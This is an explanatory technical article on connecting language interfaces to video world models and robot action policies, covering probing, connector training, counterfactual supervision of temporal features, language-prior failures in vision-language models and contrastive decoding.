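# Attaching language interfaces to non-linguistic world models and action policies

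## Where language can be attached to a system that predicts or acts

A network trained on video can predict what happens next in a scene, and a network trained on recorded arm movements can pick up a cup, even if neither was trained on any language. A language interface lets a person give such a system an instruction, ask what its camera shows or correct a mistake. Engineers usually build the interface from a large language model (a network trained to continue text) or from a smaller network that only converts text into numbers. They can attach it at several places in the system, and the choice of place limits what the words can influence.

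### The parts of a kitchen robot

For example, a robot arm might stand beside a kitchen counter, with a camera above it. A mug and a bowl are on the counter, and someone wants the mug in the sink.

The part that moves the arm is the *policy*, a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write it in a general form:

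$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid h_t, c)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of observations and movements up to time $t$, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next short run of movements, called an *action chunk*. The policy $\pi$ gives a probability for each possible chunk, and $\theta$ stands for the network's trained weights. Language can enter through the task context $c$, as an instruction in words, though $c$ can also be a photograph of the finished task or a numerical reward. A policy can also omit $c$ and repeat the one task it learned.

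A *world model* predicts how a scene will change. In the notation of Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*,

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f_{WM}(z_t, a_t)$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed description of the counter now, $a_t$ is a proposed movement, and $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the predicted description afterwards. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a homelier account: a world model keeps an agent from trying to walk through walls. With one, the robot can compare several ways of pushing the mug and carry out only the push that ends well. Nothing in the equation has to be a word.

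The compressed description comes from an *encoder*, a network that turns camera frames into lists of numbers. The encoder cuts each frame into small patches, and each patch becomes a *token*, the unit that such networks process. (In a language model, a token is a word or part of one.) For each token, the encoder outputs an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that summarises what the network has extracted about that patch and its surroundings. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video encoder from Meta that turns one frame of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 vectors of 1,408 numbers each. The network learns to produce these numbers during training, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

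Few groups train all of this from scratch. Most start with a *backbone*, a large network that already has general training, and *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For the kitchen robot, those would be recordings of a person steering the arm through kitchen tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of robot policies that take instructions, reports that several systems adapt to a new task with about 50 such demonstrations.

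### What "non-linguistic" means

A system is largely non-linguistic if it learned from video or movement without words. One example is V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video by filling in hidden parts of clips. Another is a policy that learned to move mugs by imitating recorded arm movements.

A non-linguistic encoder may still produce different vectors for a mug and a bowl, or for pouring and wiping, because those differences help it predict the next moment of a video. But it has no link between those differences and the words "mug" and "bowl", so the language interface has to supply one.

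"Largely" covers mixed cases such as video generators. Many of them take a caption as input, so their training included words, but only as a condition for generating pixels. Kadam and Parsa relay an argument from the developers of UniWAM, a robot system built on video prediction, about what each kind of pretraining leaves out. A model pretrained on images and text has learned what objects mean, but when it becomes a robot policy, it learns physics only from the robot's own movements. A model pretrained on video has the reverse problem: it can predict how a scene will develop, but its training did not teach it to carry out instructions or reason in words.

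### Five attachment points

| Where language attaches | What goes in | What comes out | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector from a video encoder to a language model | Video and a question | An answer in words | The connector, and often the language model too |
| Planner above separate skills | An instruction, camera images, a list of skills | The next skill to run, or a short instruction for it | The skills; the planner usually comes ready-made |
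| Generated code | An instruction, camera images, a description of the robot's functions | A program that calls those functions | In the simplest case, nothing |
| Policy on a language backbone | An instruction, camera images, joint readings | An action chunk | The backbone, by fine-tuning, and new layers that produce movements |
| Text input to a video model | A sentence and recent frames | Future frames, sometimes with robot movements | The video model; the text encoder usually comes ready-made |

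With a connector, the kitchen robot can talk about the mug but not move it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the connector sits between an image encoder and a language model and is often a single linear layer. It converts the encoder's embeddings into vectors of the kind the language model already handles, so the model takes in patches of the picture much as it takes in words. The result is a *vision-language model*, or VLM.

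A planner also produces words, but another component acts on them. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a current example, in which developers declare the low-level controls that the model may call. SiliconANGLE reports that ER 2 makes a plan and can then send instructions to separate models that turn them into movement. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a similar set-up on the company's four-legged robot. The language model had a finite set of tools, each a small script that translated the model's output into a call to the robot's own software. A planner can use only the tools it is given, so if the kitchen robot has no tool for wiping, it cannot wipe the counter however the request is phrased.

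Generated code loosens that limit somewhat, because a program can combine the robot's functions with loops, measurements and conditions that nobody prepared in advance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, controls robot arms this way. Kadam and Parsa distinguish it from models that output movements directly.

Those models, called *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), are policies built on a language backbone. A VLA feeds the instruction and the camera image into one pretrained network and outputs movements, often through an *action expert*, a smaller network that converts the backbone's internal state into continuous motion.

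In a video model, a text encoder turns the sentence into vectors that steer the prediction of future frames. Lu and colleagues note that some text encoders summarize the whole sentence, while others produce a vector for each token, which keeps finer detail. If the video model also learns to output the robot's movements, it becomes a *world action model* (WAM). If a person explores the generated scene instead, the scene is an interactive world like those Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces.

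One system can combine these designs. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, writes a subtask in text before it produces movements, so it contains a small planner. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) lists both controlling robots directly and steering video world models among the uses of one language model.

For oversight, the most useful difference in the table is what passes between the language interface and the system it is attached to. A person can read a planner's instruction or a generated program, and a filter can check it, before the arm moves, whereas embeddings can't be inspected this way without further tools. But readable instructions can leave out a lot of detail. "Pick up the mug" describes very little about the mug, and the skill that carries out the instruction has to work out the missing details again, or they are lost.

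### Why people want the interface

The most ordinary reason to attach language to such a system is to tell a robot what to do. The robot planner that Assran and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2 takes its goals as pictures. To have the arm move an object from one place to another, they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in position. They acknowledge that language may be a more natural way to give goals outside the laboratory. In a kitchen, somebody would have to photograph the mug in the sink before asking the robot to put it there. The photograph would also specify things nobody cares about, such as where the bowl stands, and it could not express a condition such as "unless it's still full".

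People also want to correct a robot while it works. Hi Robot, which places a language-based planner above a VLA, accepts user corrections mid-task, as Kadam and Parsa describe. Without a way to give such corrections, a person who wants different behaviour may have to record new demonstrations and fine-tune the model again.

The remaining reason has more to do with safety. Language models contain a great deal of written knowledge, for instance that mixing bleach and vinegar produces a toxic gas, and their developers train them to decline harmful requests. A policy trained only on arm recordings has neither the knowledge nor the training to refuse, so it would pour bleach into vinegar as it would any other liquid. A robot built around a language model might inherit both. There is some early support for it inheriting knowledge. Kadam and Parsa credit RT-2, the first VLA, with generalising to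 new meanings after joint training on robot recordings and web data. Refusals are harder to carry over because they are normally sentences, and a policy that outputs only arm movements cannot express one unless its designers add a way to stop.

### Present, passed on, used

Suppose a robot is told to turn a mug upside down on the drying rack, but the mug is full of hot coffee. For the robot to hold back, three conditions must be met. The information that the mug is full must be *present* somewhere in the system, such as in the encoder's embeddings. It must be *passed on* to the component that produces the plan or the movement. That component must also *use* it, meaning that its output would be different if the mug were empty. A system can meet one condition and fail the next, and the same evidence rarely shows whether all three are met.

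Researchers usually test for presence with a *linear probe*. They would collect frames of full and empty mugs, run them through the encoder without changing it, and train a simple classifier on the vectors that come out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, gives the formula:

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

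The vector $h_\ell$ holds the network's activations at layer $\ell$. Training sets only the weights $W_{\text{probe}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{probe}}$, and $g$ turns the resulting score into a prediction such as "full". If the probe classifies new frames correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

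A successful probe does not show that the system uses the information the probe found. The same review points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method's shortcomings in language research, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this problem on artificial data. In that study, probes recovered a property well above chance even when the property varied as random noise and so could not have helped with the task the model had learned.

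Whether information gets through depends on the junction. In two widely used VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert receives the scene and the instruction only through the backbone's embeddings (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026), so it cannot recover anything the backbone drops. Probing both sides of a junction can show whether information is lost there. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) did this for diagrams and found that properties a probe could read in the vision encoder were still readable in the part of the language model that takes in the image, even though the predictions failed.

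Testing whether a model uses information requires an intervention: changing one thing and observing the effect on the output. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six vision-language models (VLMs) by blurring the part of an image that a question was about. On a set of 83 examples, probes on the models' own encoders distinguished blurred from clean images 72 to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer changed in only 2 to 11% of cases. These results are limited because Zhang chose the examples on which one of the six models had barely reacted to the blur, and because the probes detected blur, not the right answer to the question.

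Robots show a similar gap. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on simulated tabletop scenes they had mastered, but changed the instruction to name a different object that was in view and within reach. The policies still went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3% of attempts. In the two VLAs among the four, linear probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This was an easier test than it sounds, because the probes read the vectors of the instruction's own tokens, where the object's name had just been entered.

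*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead probed a WAM's vectors for the image patches covering the candidate objects, to test whether they marked the requested one. The probes averaged 51.5%, barely better than a coin toss, in a policy that mostly ignored instructions. They averaged 77.5% after training that made the policy follow instructions much more often. The two studies probed different kinds of policy, so the comparison only suggests that saying information is "present" in a policy means little without saying where. The vectors for the sentence can encode the word "mug" while almost nothing in the vectors for the image marks the mug as the object to grasp.

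Ji and colleagues also complicate the idea of unused information. They amplified the weak instruction signal inside a WAM without retraining it, and its success rate at picking up the named object rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. If the later layers had not used that signal at all, amplifying it should have changed little. They attribute the original failures to a bias learned in training, towards the object the policy usually grasped in that scene, which outweighed the signal. On this account, a model can use an instruction to varying degrees, and a test of that use needs instructions that conflict with the bias.

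## Connecting a video encoder to a language model

Developers who connect a video encoder to a language model usually pick an encoder that was already trained on captions, such as CLIP or SigLIP, because its vectors correspond to language from the start. V-JEPA 2 is harder to connect because it was trained without any text, so the link between its vectors and words has to come entirely from training after developers join the two networks.

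### From clip to answer

For their largest question-answering system, Assran and colleagues had the encoder divide each clip into blocks 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep, with one output vector per block. Two frames of 384 by 384 pixels therefore produce 576 vectors (24 rows of 24), or 288 per frame. The connector, a small network that typically has two layers, converts each vector to the width that the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then receives the converted vectors and the question's tokens as one sequence and writes an answer. A clip of 32 frames fills 9,216 positions in that sequence, so some connectors also merge vectors. In smaller experiments, Assran and colleagues used a connector that reduced the number of vectors by a factor of 4 to 16.

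Training compares the model's answer with a reference text. If $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the encoder's vectors, $C$ is the connector, $q$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the reference answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y_t \mid C(z_1),\dots,C(z_n),\, q,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

The training loss falls as the model gives the reference words a higher probability. It has no term that measures whether the model used any particular part of the video.

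Training had three stages. The first updated only the connector, using captioned images. The second also updated the language model, using image captions and questions about images, and the third added captions and questions about videos. In total, the system trained on 88.5 million pairs, each matching text with an image or a video.

The combined model scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, which covers memory, physics and other skills, and 76.9% on TempCompass, a multiple-choice test about events in time. It scored 44.5% on MVP, where a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both of two nearly identical videos, and 40.3% on TOMATO, a test of reasoning over several frames. In 2025 it led models of its size on five of seven benchmarks. Until then, the common view was that an encoder needed language in its own training to work well with a language model.

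Assran and colleagues also ran smaller comparisons with 18 million pairs and a different language model, Qwen2-7B. In one variant they froze the encoder after video training, so that the score would depend on what its features already contained. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 across the seven benchmarks, against 49.1 for the best of three image encoders and 48.1 for SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP. The third image encoder, DINOv2, had also learned without language, and it came last with 45.7. All three image encoders process each frame separately, so V-JEPA 2's advantage may come mostly from encoding several frames together, which weakens the result as evidence for training without language.

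In the other variant, called end-to-end, the encoder's weights changed along with the rest. The average rose to 54.4 at the same size and resolution. The largest gain was on PerceptionTest, from 72.0 to 77.7. The score on TemporalBench, a test of fine detail over time, fell from 33.3 to 32.3.

### Description without command

None of this lets a person tell V-JEPA 2's robot planner what to do. The planner, which takes its goals as pictures, is a separate network on top of the same encoder. It encodes the goal picture as $z_g$, predicts the scene that would follow from a candidate series of movements $\hat{a}_{1:T}$, and searches for the series with the smallest difference:

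$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the predictor, $s_k$ is the current position of the gripper and $z_k$ encodes the current camera image. A spoken goal would have to be converted to a $z_g$ in the encoder's space. The connector maps from that space into the language model's, so the language model can describe the mug on the counter but can't give the planner a target. Assran and colleagues leave to future work a model that embeds sentences in the encoder's space.

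### What the captions leave out

It is hard to tell from the benchmark averages which parts of a video the finished model uses. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) tested video language models on simple clips of one object moving left, right, up or down. Most performed near chance, and most of the exceptions got their scores by favouring certain answers. The paper's remedy was to train on questions about direction while also training the connector to predict the object's motion from the difference between neighbouring frames. This raised accuracy on synthetic clips from 25.9% to 85.9%.

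There are two likely places for the fault. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) studied whether models can tell forward from backward playback. It found that encoders built for video hold strong information about playback direction, but that it often gets lost on the way to the language model. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) found a case where the language model received the information but did not use it.

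Kim and colleagues' test shows the same clip twice in one picture, one copy above the other. Both copies have the same number of frames, so if one covers a longer stretch of the original, everything in it moves faster. The model is asked whether the upper copy is faster, slower or the same speed, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. The test has 540 items, made from clips that no model had trained on, with speed ratios (1.6, 2.5 and 4.0) that never occur in training.

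They connected a frozen encoder from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), the successor to V-JEPA 2, to a language model of about two billion parameters and trained on an ordinary mixture of captions and questions. A linear probe could read the right answer from the encoder's features on 86.7% of the items and from the connector's output on 83.5%, but on only 47 to 54% at the position where the language model produces its answer. The model answered 33.7% of the items correctly, and in 89% of cases re-timing the clip did not change its answer.

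Captions allow this because each mentions only a few things about its clip. For a video captioned "a person puts a mug in the sink", the model can reduce the loss by recognising a person, a mug and a sink, all of which appear in a single frame. Only a word or two of the caption depends on the direction of the movement, and none depends on its speed. Other captions do mention speed, but the model can often infer it from other things in the clip. For example, it can learn to call a racing car fast from the car's appearance.

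The training data did include speed words. In a closely related mixture, Kim and colleagues counted about 21,000 training rows with words such as "faster" or "slow motion" over the first 8,000 steps, but the model trained on it still scored only 36.1% on the speed items. A better encoder did not help on its own either. They note that in Meta's controlled comparison, V-JEPA 2.1 did worse than V-JEPA 2 on TOMATO and TemporalBench under the same recipe.

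### Clips that differ only in the change

The remedy of Kim and colleagues was to add questions whose answers depend on how the clip plays. A program takes a clip from a public collection, alters it and works out the new answer from the alteration:

- It plays a clip of someone opening a rice cooker backwards, so that "opening" becomes "closing".
- It mirrors a clip of an object moving left, so that the answer becomes "right".
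- It re-times one of two copies, so that "the same" becomes "faster" or "slower".

They call this counterfactual supervision. It has fourteen constructions, and others join clips in a chosen order, repeat an action a set number of times or slide a window across still footage to imitate a moving camera. Across the set, the program balances the answers and the lengths of the options, and corrects for options that a language model would favour from the words alone. The altered clips made up only about 6% of the rows drawn in training, and the rest were the same mixture of captions and questions as before.

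A little algebra shows why this works. Let $z(v)$ be the features of a clip and $z(Tv)$ those of its altered version. Their average $c$ is what the two share, such as the kitchen, the hands and the cooker, and half their difference $d$ is what the alteration changed:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(v) + z(Tv)\big), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(v) - z(Tv)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores a clip as $g \cdot z$, where $g$ is a set of learned weights, and outputs "opening" if the score is positive. The original clip then scores $g\cdot c + g\cdot d$ and the reversed clip scores $g\cdot c - g\cdot d$. If the shared content contributes $g\cdot c = 2$ and the change contributes $g\cdot d = 1$, the scores are 3 and 1, so the model outputs "opening" for both clips and is wrong about the reversed one. If the shared content contributes 0, the scores are 1 and −1, and both outputs are correct. Kim and colleagues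 prove that for any fixed contribution from the change, the loss on the pair is lowest when the shared content contributes 0.

The proof treats the model as linear and assumes it can adjust the two contributions separately. Real networks may not meet these assumptions, so the paper also measured the split in the trained models. On the unseen speed ratios, the change accounted for 98% of the squared score after counterfactual supervision and 2% without it. In practice, most altered clips didn't have their partner in the training data, and the speed questions had no partners at all. For those, training had to rely on the balance of answers across the whole set.

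| Where the speed answer was read | Captions and questions only | With altered clips added |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the frozen encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe on the connector's output | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Probe in the language model, at the answer position | 47–54% | about 96% from layer 18 on |
| The model's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

These figures are from after 8,000 training steps. By the end of training, at about 27,000 steps, 98.7% of the model's answers were correct. The encoder was the same in both columns, so the gain came from how the connector and the language model learned to use its features.

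Several checks provide evidence against the model having merely learned a puzzle format, a concern because the test items came from the same program as the training clips. When Kim and colleagues replaced each clip with its middle frame, repeated, the average score over six such test sets fell from 95.0% to 37.9%, so the layout of the picture did not give away the answers. The model also scored 93.9% when the two speeds played one after the other, an arrangement that no training clip used for speed. It improved by 62.9 percentage points on the speed questions in TOMATO, which other researchers had written about other videos.

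Training on more questions about time was not enough by itself. In one control, Kim and colleagues replaced all the altered clips with a single task, telling forward from reversed playback. The model got 95.9% correct on new clips, but its answers about speed stayed near chance and its average score on twelve benchmarks didn't improve. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* reports that similar training did help on broader tests of temporal reasoning, though the gain that Kim and colleagues cite from it is only 1.3 points on one benchmark. The two papers also locate the loss of temporal information in different places, perhaps because their connectors differ. Kim and colleagues say the earlier paper attributed the loss to connectors that compress a clip through a set of learned queries. Their own connector keeps the vectors in order of time and place, and it lost only about three points.

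Counterfactual supervision leaves much unsolved. On ordinary benchmark questions where reversing the video should flip the answer, Kim and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model got both versions right 47.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the best open model of similar size. On benchmarks that depend more on general knowledge, their models trail rivals trained on more data. Each of their models processes 32 frames per clip and was trained only once.

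### The same training on a text-aligned encoder

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. It encodes each frame separately, so a reversed clip produces the same vectors in the opposite order. No single vector indicates the direction of time, so a language model can recover it only by comparing vectors from different positions. Changing the clip's speed changes which frames are selected, and how those frames differ depends on the scene.

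To compare encoders, they measured whether an alteration shifts the features in the same direction from one video to the next:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\,y\,d\,] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is +1 or −1 according to the direction of the change. If every video shifted by the same vector, $\kappa$ would be 1; if the shifts were random, it would be about 0.001. For changes of speed, it was 0.0016 in SigLIP, 0.080 in the smaller V-JEPA encoder and 0.167 in the larger one. A consistent direction is easy to learn. A simple classifier trained on eight example pairs could tell normal from half speed in new clips 66% of the time with the smaller V-JEPA encoder and 77% with the larger, but only 50% of the time, the level of chance, with SigLIP.

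The trained models differed in the same way. With the same altered clips, the SigLIP model answered 34.8% of the speed items correctly after 8,000 steps and 55.7% at the end of training, compared with 98.7% for the V-JEPA model. Kim and colleagues conclude that the encoder limits what information a language model can read, and that supervision determines which of that information it does read.

SigLIP's weakness could come from its text alignment or from its being limited to single frames. Two other encoders help separate these explanations. ViCLIP learned from captions but relates frames to one another, and it also had almost no consistent direction for reversal or mirroring, though it had some for speed (0.042). VideoMAE learned without text by predicting hidden pixels. Its direction for speed was far more consistent than V-JEPA's, at 0.632, but its direction for reversal was nearly as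 inconsistent as ViCLIP's. So both the training objective and the kind of motion seem to matter. Kim and colleagues built language models only on V-JEPA and SigLIP, so it is unknown how well models built on ViCLIP or VideoMAE would answer questions.

### How far to trust the probe

The case against captions rests partly on linear probes, but the same experiments show that probes can underestimate what a language model can learn from an encoder. A probe on SigLIP's frozen features answered the speed question correctly 36.4% of the time, barely above chance, yet the language model eventually reached 55.7% on the same items. The features held the information in relations between vectors that a simple probe could not use. Even a high probe score can be an underestimate. The probe on V-JEPA, which first reduced the features to 64 dimensions, scored 86.7%, while the trained language model scored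 98.7% with the same encoder.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model used the information by removing it. They estimated eight directions in the features that respond to a change of speed and deleted them from every vector that entered the language model. On clips that speed up or slow down, some of them played backwards, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. When they instead deleted random directions that carried as much of the signal, accuracy was 97.2%. In the model trained only on captions and questions, deleting the speed directions, along with those for reversal and mirroring, changed accuracy on the speed ratios only from 33.3% to 33.5%. This lack of change is better evidence that the model did not use the information than the probe scores alone.

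However, the deletion was incomplete. On the 540 speed-ratio items, the counterfactually trained model still scored 91.5% without its eight speed directions, so it must have used other features as well.

### Predicting an embedding instead of words

Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, kept V-JEPA 2 frozen and changed what the rest of the system learns to produce. A network called the predictor takes the encoder's vectors and a question, and outputs one vector, its estimate of the embedding of the whole answer. A text encoder computes the embedding $S_Y$ of the reference answer, and training reduces the distance $D$ between that and the estimate $\hat{S}_Y$:

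$$\mathcal{L} = D(\hat{S}_Y, S_Y)$$

The loss also pushes the embeddings of different answers apart, because otherwise the two networks could minimize it by giving every answer the same vector. A separate decoder turns the estimate into words when someone needs them.

Predicting embeddings instead of words is attractive because a question often has several good answers. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" both correctly describe what will happen if someone flips a light switch down, but they have no words in common. A model that predicts words has to learn each phrasing, whereas a text encoder can give the two similar embeddings. Chen and colleagues compared the approaches using the same data and the same image encoder (not V-JEPA 2). After 15 million samples, the embedding model, with half as many trainable parameters, scored 14.8 on a standard measure of caption quality, and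 the word-predicting model scored 7.1.

It also suits continuous video. The system can monitor its predicted embeddings and produce text only when they change, which cut decoding steps by a factor of about 2.85 at the same caption quality. For question answering, it picks the candidate answer whose embedding is nearest to its prediction. This gave 61.5% on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, comparable to older vision-language models. Chen and colleagues do not present it as a general replacement for models that generate words, because those models remain better at reasoning and using tools.

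The new target doesn't remove the problem with captions either. If a caption leaves out speed, the predictor can match its embedding without representing speed. Before any fine-tuning, VL-JEPA still scored 19.3% on Something-Something v2, where many labels differ only in how an object moves, while three families of caption-trained encoders scored at most 9.3%. But VL-JEPA was the only one of these models built on V-JEPA 2, so its higher score may be due to that encoder.

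Embeddings can also miss important differences in meaning. Chen and colleagues gave the text encoder two descriptions with the same meaning and a third with two objects swapped, then checked whether the embeddings of the matching pair were the most similar. They were in 42.0% of cases before the encoder was fine-tuned on questions and in 29.8% afterward. Guessing would give about a third. The rival text encoders scored at most 30.6%.

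## When a model's language expectations override what it sees

A model that doesn't use part of a video still gives an answer, often from its *language prior*, which is the answer it would predict from the words alone. For example, a language model can answer "four" without a picture when someone asks how many legs a dog has. Many models still answer "four" when the picture contradicts the prior by showing a dog with five legs.

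### Where the expectation comes from

Language models learn many of these expectations from text, before anyone connects them to a camera. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US flag, whose 50 stars and 13 stripes a model can learn about without seeing a flag. Later training on pictures does little to stop a model from answering from memory, because nearly all the dogs in the pictures have four legs, so recalling "four" lowers the training loss as much as counting the legs does.

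The picture can also trigger the expectation. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of things in their questions with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and accuracy hardly changed. The models must have recognised the parrot by sight and then recalled how many legs parrots have. This produces the same wrong answer, although strictly speaking the prior does not come from the words alone. Words can add to the effect. When Vo and colleagues wrote the brand's name on pictures of altered logos, counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

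The problem is older than these models. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues worked on overcoming language priors in 2018, in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. Question sets of that period paired each question with two similar pictures that had different answers.

### Removing, blurring and editing the picture

To detect a prior, researchers compare the answer a model gives with the picture to the answer it gives with no picture, a degraded one or an edited one. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, combined these comparisons. In one of their pictures, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They first ran each model without the picture and kept an item only if the expected answer won, which confirmed that the model had the prior. Then they showed the picture and computed a margin:

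$$m = \ell(\text{eagle}) - \ell(\text{parrot})$$

Here $\ell$ is the *logit*, the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. A positive margin means that the model favours the picture's answer. On the main set of about 400 items per model, eleven open models favoured the picture's answer on 64 to 82% of items. They favoured the prior's answer on the rest, although nothing obscured the picture.

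Next they blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted the results with a simple formula:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{picture wins}) = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the picture, $\pi$ is the strength of the prior, measured without a picture, and "logit" means the logarithm of the odds. Both weights, $a$ and $b$, were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. Clarity also mattered in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The two effects are additive, so a clearer picture helps whether the prior is weak or strong. But together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items, too little to predict how a model will respond to a particular picture.

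A blur test can easily go wrong because some models shrink every picture to 336 or even 224 pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a full-size photograph. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the originals for three such models, the blur seemed to have no effect. An effect appeared only when they blurred the pictures after shrinking them.

The models do use the part of the picture that contradicts the prior. Blurring only the unexpected object lowered the margin by an average of 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model, while removing the colour from an equal area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. On heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object raised the picture's win rate by 10 to 35 points. But on clear pictures, sharpening the object did not help, and cropping to it usually made the results worse.

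Vankadaru and DuTell also traced the evidence through the network. Between 53 and 74% of the way through the layers, it reaches the position where the model produces its answer, and it takes much the same route whether or not the picture and the prior agree. They then amplified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between positions) that contributed most to the answer matching the picture. Across the nine models they tested, this recovered that answer in only 12 to 33% of the cases where the prior had overridden it. So there seems to be no separate override mechanism that a developer could switch off.

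### Counting on altered pictures

Edited pictures are the most direct test because the edits make the usual answer wrong. Vo and colleagues used image generators to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other patterns. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. On the altered animals alone, their accuracy was 2%. A linear probe could read the number of legs from vision encoders with 95% accuracy, so the information was probably present. This is only indirect evidence about the five models, because their encoders are not public. The scores are out of date: *SABRE* (Lan,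 Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark.

An answer can match the prior without coming from it, since a model that overlooks the fifth leg will also answer "four". The test by Alzahrani and colleagues better separates overlooking a part from relying on the prior, because it also removes parts and sometimes adds more than one. It has 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as ears, wheels or tails.

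With extended reasoning switched off, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. In 77% of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the usual count. When 25 people saw each edited picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was right 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on edited ones, so a high score on ordinary pictures is little evidence that a model is counting.

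The models gave the usual count 64 to 67% of the time when parts had been removed, compared with 22 to 36% when parts had been added. The results for removed parts are the most telling because overlooking a leg can't explain an answer of "four" for a three-legged dog. The model has reported a leg that isn't there. Some errors do reflect weak counting, since accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

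Lan and colleagues built a harder set of questions by keeping only those that Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed and then having people check them. Six models averaged 22.6% on this set. Such failures are therefore still easy to find, but the average doesn't measure how common they are, because the questions were selected for difficulty.

Video tests can apply the same idea with minimal pairs, as MVP does, or with impossible events. For example, Kim and colleagues' altered training clips include simulated scenes in which an object vanishes, along with a question about whether the event is possible.

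### Contrastive decoding

If a degraded picture makes a model rely more on its prior, researchers can also use that picture to estimate the prior and subtract it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed this approach, called *contrastive decoding*, for pictures in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. As they gradually added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model's score for "black" fell, and it came to favour "yellow" and "green".

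Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the picture $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$, and combines the two logits for each possible next token $y$:

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v', x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. Suppose a model sees a five-legged dog and produces these scores:

| Answer | With the clear picture | With the degraded picture | Combined score, α = 1 |
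|---|---|---|---|
| "four" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 |
| "five" | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.2 = 3.0 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "four". But "four" scores just as well without a usable picture, so its score doesn't depend on what the picture shows. The correction selects "five" instead, because its score does depend on the picture.

As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR*, this correction works only if degrading the picture lowers the right answer's score more than the wrong one's. In the example, "five" loses 1.4 and "four" loses nothing. If "four" lost 1.5, perhaps because most of what the picture shows is an ordinary dog, the combined scores would be 3.5 for "four" and 3.0 for "five", and the correction would widen the wrong answer's lead.

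Subtraction can also penalise grammar and common sense, because they still shape the model's predictions when the picture is noisy. Leng and colleagues therefore exclude any token whose probability with the clear picture is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. The method needs no training, but *First Logit Boosting* (2026) points out that running the model twice at every step takes more computation.

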